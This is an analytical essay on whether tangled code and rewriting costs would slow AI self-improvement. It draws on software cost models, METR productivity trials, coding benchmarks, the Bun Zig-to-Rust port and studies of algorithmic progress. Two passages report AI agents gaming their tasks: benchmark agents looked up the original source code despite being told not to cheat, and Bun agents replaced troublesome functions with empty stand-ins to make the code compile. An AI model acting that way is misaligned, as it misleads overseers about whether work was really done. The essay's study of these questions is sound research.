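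Reuse could save a great deal of effort on a whole project. Two of the seven simulators each had 13,700 statements. The earlier one reused 38% of its code, mostly with changes or in small pieces, and took 72 staff-months. The later one consisted entirely of reused code, 89% of it unchanged, and took 16 staff-months. Some of the difference must come from the team's growing experience with simulators. The savings also required earlier work by NASA to design general architectures that later projects could share.

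Some of the best evidence in the argument between Hanson and Lemire comes from NASA. Its FORTRAN programmers had built separate libraries for particular kinds of mission, and its Ada programmers had written general templates that took the details of the mission as inputs. Both groups reused most of their code while the missions stayed similar. After a major change in the type of application, the share of code reused unchanged fell below 10% in FORTRAN but stayed at 40 to 50% in Ada. Hanson was right that code can fit one context too closely to survive a move to another, but its designers have some control over how closely it fits.

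### The case against rewriting, and its exceptions

The best-known argument against starting again is Joel Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000). Netscape had decided to rewrite its once-dominant browser from scratch and went almost three years without a major release. Spolsky called this the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. He argued that old code is often ugly because it contains years of fixes for problems found in real use, and that a team that throws the code away will have to find all those problems again. He also thought that programmers believe old code is messier than it is because reading code is harder than writing it.

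Netscape is a single case, though, and Microsoft was giving away a rival browser with Windows at the time. The rewritten code later became the basis of Firefox, which was a success. Whether the rewrite failed depends on whether you judge it by the company or the software, and over what period.

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the system that Lehman later studied. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he told managers to plan to throw one version away, because they would end up doing it anyway. He also warned of a "second-system effect", in which designers who were careful the first time load their next system with every idea they had left out. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the first version is an early trial with few users and the team limits its ambitions for the second. In the 1995 edition, Brooks withdrew the advice about throwing one away. He wrote that it was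 too simple because it assumed that a team builds the whole system in one pass, and that he now preferred to grow a program gradually from a small working version.

These are experienced people's judgements about a few projects, and the rewrites we hear about are a selective sample. People write essays about a famous company's failed rewrite, but users don't notice one that goes smoothly, and one that a manager cancels after six months may never become public. Firms also tend to rewrite their worst code, so a simple comparison between rewritten and edited programs would be unfair to rewriting. A good study would list projects when their owners were deciding whether to rewrite, and follow all of them. The NASA studies are more systematic than the stories, but they compare components within projects, so they don't show how whole rewrites turn out.

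The cost model at least shows when Spolsky's advice should hold. For routine maintenance, COCOMO II adds a penalty of at most 50% for unfamiliar, badly structured code. Suppose a program has 100,000 lines, and its owners need to add or change 20,000 lines a year. With the full penalty, that is as much work as writing 30,000 new lines. If they rewrote the program and came to know the new version thoroughly, the penalty would disappear, saving them 10,000 lines' worth of work a year. It would take ten years for these savings to equal the work of the rewrite, and longer if the new code decayed too.

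So messy code alone is rarely enough reason to start again. But if the program needs a new architecture, changing half of it can take more work than rewriting it all straight away. On these numbers, Spolsky's advice is compatible with Hanson's claim that people are sometimes forced to start over.

Better tools can reduce the work of rewriting a program. In one re-engineering project described in the manual, software translated 80% of the old program automatically, and the job took 35 person-months instead of the 152 estimated with COCOMO. The share that could be translated automatically was 96% for a batch-processing program, but only 50% for an interactive one. AI coding agents may be reducing this work much further.

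### From the cost of a change to the difficulty of finding one

Nearly all of this evidence is about comparison A, between editing a system and restarting it. For that comparison, it supports the premise when changes are small, but no longer does once a team has to change about half of a badly written, unfamiliar program.

The model is also relevant to comparison B, which depends on how quickly successive gains become more expensive. In the table of costs, a small change (AAF of 10) costs 2.8 times as much with the worst ratings as with the best. If a program went from the best ratings to the worst over twenty rounds of improvement (an invented but not absurd number), each round would cost about 5% more than the one before. In the earlier toy example, progress would still accelerate if each round increased the supply of effort by more than that. The owners could also escape the penalty at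 any time by paying for a rewrite. Tangled code therefore seems unlikely to slow self-improvement much, unless real programs decay much faster than the model allows.

But this covers only the effort of carrying out a change that somebody has already specified. A manager who uses the formula has to enter how much of the design will change, so somebody must already know what the new design is. The formula leaves out the years of work spent finding that design, including work on ideas that failed. COCOMO II would estimate almost no effort for a ten-line change to an AI's training code, even if it took a hundred experiments to find those ten lines. For the same reason, the evidence is barely relevant to comparison C, since it covers the effort of fitting a new subsystem into an old program but not the difficulty of thinking of one worth fitting.

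Modern AI widens this gap, because the training code is small compared with the weights it produces. A developer who found that code hopelessly tangled could probably rewrite it for much less than the cost of a large training run. The weights are far harder to understand than any spaghetti code, but developers don't edit them line by line, so SU has no sensible value for them. The formula works best for the scaffold, which is ordinary software.

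## How AI coding agents do on new and existing code

COCOMO II's constants describe human programmers, and different things may be hard for AI. Programmers call it greenfield work when they write new software that doesn't have to fit existing code, and brownfield work when they change existing software. A person who joins a brownfield project may need weeks to learn the code. An AI coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, can read thousands of lines in minutes, but it usually remembers nothing of them in the next session unless it has left itself notes.

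"AI is better at greenfield work" can mean that AI speeds up human programmers more on new code than on existing code, or that an agent working alone is more likely to succeed on new code. Researchers have tested the two claims separately, and the results seem to support one and contradict the other.

### Programmers working with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they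 mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Machine-learning experts had predicted a saving of 38%, and economists 39%. The developers forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their error was specific to AI.

Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five explanations of the slowdown, though the trial was too small to be sure of any one of them. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they said that it performed worse in large codebases and didn't use the unwritten knowledge they had built up. In COCOMO II's terms, unfamiliarity with the code added almost nothing to the developers' effort but the full penalty to the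 AI's. A newcomer to the same code might have gained from AI, so the trial is much weaker evidence about brownfield work in general than about experts working in their own code. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on small greenfield projects, which they didn't test.

In an older trial, reported in the 2023 paper *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, programmers wrote a simple JavaScript web server from scratch as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues give the speedup from GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant, as 56%. Comparing the two trials doesn't show that AI helps much more with new code, because the programmers and tools also differed. Becker and colleagues also point out that a basic web server is unlike most programming and probably resembles a lot of the AI's training data.

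METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

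The new developers' projects included more greenfield work, yet their measured speedup was smaller. This is only weak evidence against a greenfield advantage, because the two groups differed in other ways and the intervals overlap. The tasks that never entered the trials are a bigger problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial says that large, open-ended greenfield work was left out because it was too hard to describe neatly, and that AI might have sped it up more. We still lack a good measurement of how much AI speeds people up on new code compared with old.

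### Agents working alone

As AI takes over more of the work, how much it helps experts matters less and what it can do without them matters more. Most evidence on what AI can do without an expert comes from benchmarks. The SWE-bench family gives an agent an existing project and a real bug report or feature request, then runs tests on the agent's changes. *NL2Repo-Bench*, from 2025, requires an agent to build a whole software repository from a single requirements document, starting with an empty workspace.

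*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists scores on both kinds of task for the same models:

| Model | Whole repository (NL2Repo-Bench) | Existing code (SWE-bench Verified) | Existing code (SWE-bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.3 | 96.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.9 | 85.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.1 | 82.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4 | 80.6 | 54.2 |

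Every model in the full list that has all three scores did worst on the whole-repository task. So agents seem to be better at working on existing code than at building from scratch, which is the opposite of what the trials with people hinted at.

But these numbers mostly compare small jobs with large ones. A SWE-bench task usually needs a local change, while building a whole repository can take thousands of lines. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-EVO*, tested larger changes to existing code. They took 48 releases of mature Python projects and asked agents to make all the changes in a release at once, which meant editing 21 files on average. GPT-5.2 scored 22.9% on these tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model scored 25%.

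This fall could have occurred even if large changes have no special difficulty. Le and colleagues count a release as solved only if every relevant test passes. If a release contained several independent changes and an agent had a 73% chance of getting each one right, it would get all of them right 28% of the time with four changes and 21% of the time with five. GPT-5.2's score is what we would expect if a typical release consisted of four or five ordinary tasks that all had to be solved.

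Scoring rules also vary. SWE-bench gives no partial credit on a task, whereas *Commit0*, a 2024 benchmark in which agents rebuild 54 Python libraries, measures the share of tests that pass. An agent that passes 90% of the tests in every task would score 90 under Commit0's rule and 0 under SWE-bench's. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) also describes two known flaws in some SWE-bench tasks: tests that require things the task never mentioned, and tests that a faulty solution can pass. A difference of a few points near the top of SWE-bench Verified may therefore mean very little.

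How well agents write whole programs depends greatly on the benchmark's set-up. Yang and colleagues took 200 existing programs, removed the source code, and gave agents only the working program and its documentation. No model reproduced any program completely, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, also gives agents a working program without its source, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the same model led that benchmark with 56%. In one run it rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

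The amount of work the agents did is a more likely explanation than the differences between the programs. Some of Yang and colleagues' programs are enormous, but the median has about 8,600 lines, half as many as the toolkit. In *ProgramBench*, Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program and made 93 calls, with a limit of 1,000 steps, so it usually stopped long before it had to. Agents in *MirrorCode* can run many of the tests as they work, according to Epoch AI, and a failing test shows them that the program isn't finished.

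Memorisation could inflate scores on both new and existing code, because models have probably seen many of these open-source projects during training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs they didn't appear to have memorised and failed to rebuild others they did appear to have memorised, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results. Blocking internet access is still important. When Yang and colleagues allowed access but told agents not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code.

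The difference in agents' performance on new and existing code also depends on training. *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes a small model that scored 23.8 on NL2Repo-Bench and 42.4 on SWE-bench Pro. After training on thousands of attempts at building whole repositories, it scored 46.4 and 47.6, which narrowed the gap from almost 19 points to about one. Earlier training had concentrated on bug fixes and single features, so current agents may be better at small tasks in existing code partly because they have had more training on them.

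Progress has also been quick. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on *MirrorCode*. Any ranking of greenfield and brownfield ability will probably be out of date within months.

### When agents extend their own code

Agents may do well on a project that humans have carefully maintained but leave behind code that is hard to improve. This matters for recursive self-improvement because, after a few rounds, an AI would mostly be working on code that AI had written.

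*SWE-Milestone* (2026), first released as EvoClaw, tests this fairly directly. Agents attempt the same series of changes to a project, either starting each change from the clean human version or building on their own earlier code. According to *Agentic Software* (2026), scores fell from over 80% on the isolated changes to at most 38% on the continuous ones. The tasks are the same, so their size can't explain the difference. But the drop reflects both bad structure and plain mistakes. If an agent breaks something in the second change, later changes may fail even if the code is well organised.

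*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures the code itself, using 36 problems with 196 stages in total. An agent writes a program for the first stage, then has to extend it to meet new requirements at each later stage, without seeing the earlier conversation or the tests. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other programming languages and searches for patterns in a program's structure, so an agent that designed its first version only for Python soon has to rewrite much of it.

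GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages, and no model completed a whole problem. That score is strict because the tests for each stage include those from all earlier stages. When only the core tests are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of stages.

To measure decay, Orlanski and colleagues gave each function in a program a "mass":

*mass = complexity × √(lines of code)*

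Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. "Erosion" is the share of a program's mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, with a mass of 200, and ten small functions with a mass of 20 each. Its erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the big function, raising its complexity to 30 and its length to 144 lines, that function's mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 64%.

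Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and the share of duplicated or wasteful lines rose during 75.5%. In one attempt by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, as the agent copied nearly identical code for each new option instead of writing a helper function. This resembles Parnas's "ignorant surgery", although the agent was changing code it had written itself.

Human code also decays, but apparently less. Orlanski and colleagues found average erosion of 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 human-run Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The paper's estimate that agents' code erodes five times as fast is less convincing, because it compares stages that each add a whole set of features with sampled human changes of any size. A fairer test would have people work through the same 36 problems under the same conditions.

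Agents told to avoid bad habits started with cleaner code. The instructions lowered average erosion by 34 to 58% in the three models tested, but they mostly didn't slow later decay, and strict scores fell by about two points on average. Better models might solve the problem without such instructions, since GPT-5.5 had both the highest score and the lowest erosion. But greater ability doesn't guarantee cleaner code, as Opus 4.7 wrote more eroded code than Opus 4.5.

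The cost per stage also grew by a factor of 2.2 from the first stage to the last. With an average of 5.4 stages per problem, that is an increase of nearly 20% per stage, compared with only 5% in the COCOMO II example of a decaying program. In the toy model of self-improvement, a *g* of 1.2 would slow progress down unless the supply of effort grew at least as fast. I wouldn't rely on this number, because later stages may require more work, and a larger program takes longer to read however tidy it is. The estimate also assumes that nobody ever cleans up or replaces the code.

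### The Bun port

In July 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) described how Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, a large program, in less than two weeks, moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he created Bun, works at Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, and used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite.

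Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because programmers have to manage memory themselves in Zig, and Rust's compiler catches many memory mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite it, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features. Spolsky objected to Netscape's rewrite for much the same reason, and Sumner says he would never have gone ahead under those conditions.

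He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the results into a written guide. Claude also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made corrections. When he scaled this up, as many as 64 copies worked at a time.

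The project had several false starts. The agents interfered with one another's work by running commands that affected shared files. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems, and when he found one, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

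Bun's whole test suite passed on every platform before Sumner merged the new code. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. That isn't trivial next to three salaries, so the port saved far more time than money. Sumner knows of 19 things the port broke, all since fixed, and he says the new version also fixes 128 bugs.

Willison (2026) provided some outside confirmation that the result works by finding traces of the Rust version in Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, faulted Bun's engineering habits. If he is right that habits were the problem, Rust will prevent only the kinds of mistake its compiler can catch. The estimate of three engineers for a year is untested, because nobody did the port by hand for comparison.

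### Why an existing system can help or hinder

The rewrite was hardly creation from scratch, because the agents could see from the old program what every file should do, and Sumner kept its architecture. The old program's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million individual checks.

The existing system also produced a list of tasks. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner could divide among dozens of agents. When he first ran the full test suite on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Lambert doubts that people can think of enough tasks to keep hundreds of agents busy, but here the compiler and the tests supplied them.

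Feedback of this kind helps on smaller projects too. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) says that the agents in *Commit0* couldn't fully rebuild a library, but did substantially better when they could run their code and respond to the results.

But an existing system also has requirements that its tests don't cover. In METR's first trial, the developers knew some of these requirements but hadn't written them down. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents could often write the core of a change to the same projects, but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that fails a solution with any fault that a project's maintainer would refuse to accept. On its 50 hardest tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. Cognition sells a coding agent and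 picked those tasks for their difficulty, so this score isn't comparable with SWE-bench scores, but it suggests that passing tests and satisfying maintainers are different skills.

The Bun port also ran into hidden requirements. The agents left a temporary value in the code that stores long filenames, which cut the maximum number of them from 8.4 million to 270,272. Every test passed, but some users' projects later exceeded the new limit. Bun kept most of the old fixes that Spolsky expected a rewrite to lose, because the agents translated the code closely and the tests covered much of it. But a rewrite can easily lose a fix recorded only in a strange-looking line of code.

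How well AI agents work on a program probably depends more on how much of what people want from it can be checked automatically than on whether the code is new or old. Agents are better suited to a program with thorough tests than to one whose requirements are known only to its maintainers. Starting again doesn't help much if the new program has to meet the same unwritten requirements.

The from-scratch benchmarks have the same bias towards things we can check. *Commit0*, *ProgramBench* and *MirrorCode* all start with a finished program and remove its source code. They test restarting in comparison A, where the target is known, and give little evidence about creating the first system of its kind in comparison B. A benchmark for that would be hard to build, because whoever writes the tests has to know what a correct answer looks like.

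### If rewriting becomes cheap

In the earlier COCOMO II example, rewriting 100,000 messy lines took ten years to save as much work as it required, because clean code saved only 10,000 lines' worth of work a year. If AI reduces the work of rewriting and the work of editing by the same factor, the rewrite still takes the same number of changes to make up for the work it required. But a team that makes changes ten times as fast will reach that number in one year.

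The Bun port suggests that AI may reduce the work of rewriting faster than the work of ordinary editing, at least for programs with good tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts the work of a rewrite to a thirtieth and the work of editing to a half. The rewrite takes about 3,300 lines' worth of work and saves 5,000 lines' worth a year, so within eight months it has saved as much work as it took. Owners could replace a program whenever it became awkward, and old code would be a much weaker reason to expect self-improvement to slow down.

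However, Sumner had the agents copy Bun's structure so that his team would recognise the code, and left the tidying for later. A close translation of spaghetti code keeps its tangled structure. Untangling it takes design decisions, which agents made poorly in *SlopCodeBench*. A newer model might do better, but the port isn't evidence of that.

Claude's rewrite of Bun is a small, literal case of AI improving its own scaffold, because Claude Code runs on Bun. Sumner reports that Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The rewrite didn't change the model's weights, and Sumner doesn't claim that the agent became any better at programming.

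Agents could probably port an AI developer's training code in much the same way, and check that the new version gave the same results as the old one. To improve the training recipe, they would have to find a version that gave better results, and they couldn't learn from the old code what that version looks like.

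## New designs and refinements in AI research

Researchers have tried to measure how much the training recipe has improved since 2012. Their results give some idea of whether most of the improvement came from refinements or from new designs.

### How much past progress came from new designs

Researchers usually measure an improvement by the computation it saves. If a new training method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the computation, it counts as a tenfold gain. Hernandez and Brown estimated in 2020 that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Ho and colleagues later put the gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, though one critic argued that the true figure might be ten times smaller. Developers also came to use about ten million times more raw computation, so better algorithms were not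 the main source of progress. Ho and colleagues got their estimate by comparing hundreds of published models, a method that doesn't show which changes produced the gain.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. All the tested changes together, including the move from older recurrent networks to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would predict a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap.

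That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, and the best explanation they found was in how the designs behave as they get bigger. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which lets it look directly at any earlier piece of the text. Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

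*L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)*

*L* is the loss and *C* is the computation used in training. The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* is a constant for each design, and *α* measures how quickly the loss falls as computation grows. *α* was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early style of transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. On these fits, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. The later refinements to the transformer barely changed *α*, so they save about the same share of computation at any scale.

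Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the training budgets of 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

Because gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the total number of doublings. A 3,360-fold gain is about 11.7 doublings, and the transformer supplied 8.5 of them. The change in the second row is in how to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing for a larger model, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model.

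The shares depend heavily on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider the gains from better training data (3) and better ways of splitting text into pieces (1.6) very uncertain, but if we count both, the transformer accounts for about 60% of the doublings at 2023 scale and less than half in the smallest experiments. Progress has therefore been quite different for a university group with a few GPUs than for a company with a data centre, even though both had access to the same papers.

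The 72% figure is also rough. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budgets were around 100,000 times larger than the experiments' budgets. If the gap between the two designs' values of *α* is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be from 485 to 35,860, though the transformer and the rebalancing would still supply most of it. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a September 2026 essay in which Patel and Han credit data with most of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

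Their work casts doubt on forecasts that extend past trends in efficiency. Suppose a developer trains larger transformers every year without changing the design. These models become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with a standard transformer. The yearly gain comes from using more computation on a design found years ago. A smooth historical trend in efficiency is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people, or AI systems, will keep finding improvements at the same rate.

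### Whether the transformer was a new design

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend more on new architectures than on refining the current one. But they sorted changes by whether the gain grows with scale, not by whether the design was new. Rebalancing model size and data was a refinement because it added no component, even though its gain grows with scale. Counting it as one leaves 72% for new designs, plus a little for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text.

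Even the 72% depends on what counts as new, because the transformer mostly recombined existing parts. Translation systems had used attention alongside recurrent networks since about 2014. Image-recognition researchers had introduced the shortcuts between layers that make deep networks easier to train, and the method for keeping each layer's values in a stable range dated from 2016. The transformer's designers removed the recurrent network and used attention in its place.

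Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with a plain LSTM, which has no attention, so in their comparison the transformer had a new working principle. Compared with a 2016 translation system that already had attention, it looks more like a radical simplification. New designs therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the measured progress or very little of it, depending on which older system is the baseline.

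If the transformer was a recombination of existing ideas, AI might find the next such design without inventing any new principle. But a huge number of recombinations are possible, and nearly all are useless. The hard part in 2017 was recognising that the transformer was worth developing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a different history, in which paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental, as developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Gundlach and colleagues describe much the same timeline, with long periods of refinement and rare transitions. The disagreement is mostly about what to count. Refinement takes up most of the years and probably most of the researchers' time, but a single transition may have produced most of the gain in efficiency. If so, automating refinement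 would speed up most of the work, but progress would speed up by less.

### What AI has refined

AI is already good at some kinds of refinement. Anthropic tests every new Claude model on the same task, making some training code run faster. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which lets an agent experiment on a small language model overnight. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues describe a coding agent they built that edits itself.

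| Project | Starting point | What the AI changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test | Code that trains a small model | The training code | Speed, provided the code still passes correctness checks |
| Autoresearch | A well-tuned program that trains a small language model | One file, containing the model, optimiser and training loop | Loss after five minutes of training |
| AlphaEvolve | A program and instructions from a person | The program | Whatever evaluator the user supplies |
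| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent | The agent's own code | Results on two coding benchmarks |

Anthropic tested its own models and reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The company warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a real speedup in training. But the test is the same each time, so the two models' results can still be compared.

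Autoresearch started with a system that had much less room for improvement. The blogger adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that it cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Training GPT-2 originally took 168 hours, so people and better hardware had already removed almost 99% of the time before the agent started. In one series of 276 experiments, the agent kept 29 changes. Some gains from one session didn't appear in the next, and Karpathy called the results fragile. One possible reason is that an agent that runs hundreds of experiments against the same test data will keep some changes that helped only by chance.

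The contrast between a 52-fold gain and an 11% saving resembles Yampolskiy's example of the optimising compiler. An AI can make larger gains on code that nobody has tuned than on code that experts have already optimised.

An 11% saving in time is about a 1.12-fold gain, so it would take 51 such gains to match the transformer's 352-fold gain, or about 76 if they overlapped as much as the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Karpathy's agent found about 20 changes in two days. If an agent could find a new 11% saving every two days, it would match the transformer in three to five months, but it probably couldn't keep up that pace. In Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, all the scale-independent improvements that people made over several years came to only a 2.6-fold gain, although this leaves out better data.

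AlphaEvolve has improved how a frontier model is trained. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a user gives it instructions, a first version of a program and an evaluator. Language models then propose changes to the better programs found so far, and the evaluator determines which versions are kept. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that one of its programs recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources by assigning jobs to machines more efficiently. Another found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which sped up a key calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%.

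Amdahl's law limits how much this helps. If the calculation hypothetically took 10% of the training time, making it 23% faster would shorten training by about 2%. The change also did not alter Gemini's design.

OpenAI made a larger claim in July 2026, when it said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page report on the models doesn't mention this. This makes it hard to tell whether Sol contributed any ideas of its own or carried out a plan people had given it.

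The Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest of the four to recursive self-improvement, because the agent modifies itself. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and can start again from any of them, so the versions form a tree instead of a single line. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that the system always modified its latest version, it made very little progress. This fits the earlier point that a search can get stuck if it accepts only immediate gains.

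The researchers also ran a version in which a fixed agent made all the changes. This version couldn't keep improving, which suggests that the better agents were also better at improving agents. The result is some of the most direct evidence for the optimists' idea that gains in ability feed back into the work. But the case was favourable, because the system improved itself by editing code, which was nearly the same skill it was learning. It also changed only the scaffold, and people had fixed parts of the search in advance.

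### An earlier search from empty programs

Automated search has also created learning algorithms without an existing one to refine. In 2020, *AutoML-Zero* described a system that began with empty programs. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023), which reused the set-up, explains that each program had one part to set up the variables, one to make predictions and one to learn from the results. The system filled these parts with simple operations such as adding two numbers or multiplying two matrices. It changed programs at random and kept those that classified small sets of data most accurately.

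Most of the programs the search could produce do nothing useful, but it still found neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the method behind nearly all of modern AI. When it started from an existing algorithm instead, the search found improvements that resembled well-known ones, such as taking smaller learning steps as training goes on.

In *AutoML-Zero*, a search without any insight built a working learning algorithm from scratch and also refined an existing one. But the algorithms were tiny, and people had invented the main ideas decades earlier. People had also chosen the operations and the three-part structure, which made a learning algorithm easier to find. *AutoML-Zero* is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to find a successor to the transformer. It does show that an automated search can build a new system when testing each candidate takes very little compute.

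### Research that nobody can score quickly

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on research that has no such score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was whether the personality traits of a language model can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and GPUs for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

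The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results were in, nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6.

The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. When those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents dropped them after small, weak tests and moved on to safer, less interesting ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways of detecting the loss of accuracy, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The author who reviewed the paper called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished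 with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The original authors also had months, while the agents had six days. However, a second attempt at the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. The results are reasonable evidence about agents in mid-2026, though Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. They don't show whether the next few models will have better judgement.

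Anthropic has some evidence that AI models might make better decisions than human researchers about what to do next. The company found 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the models' answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

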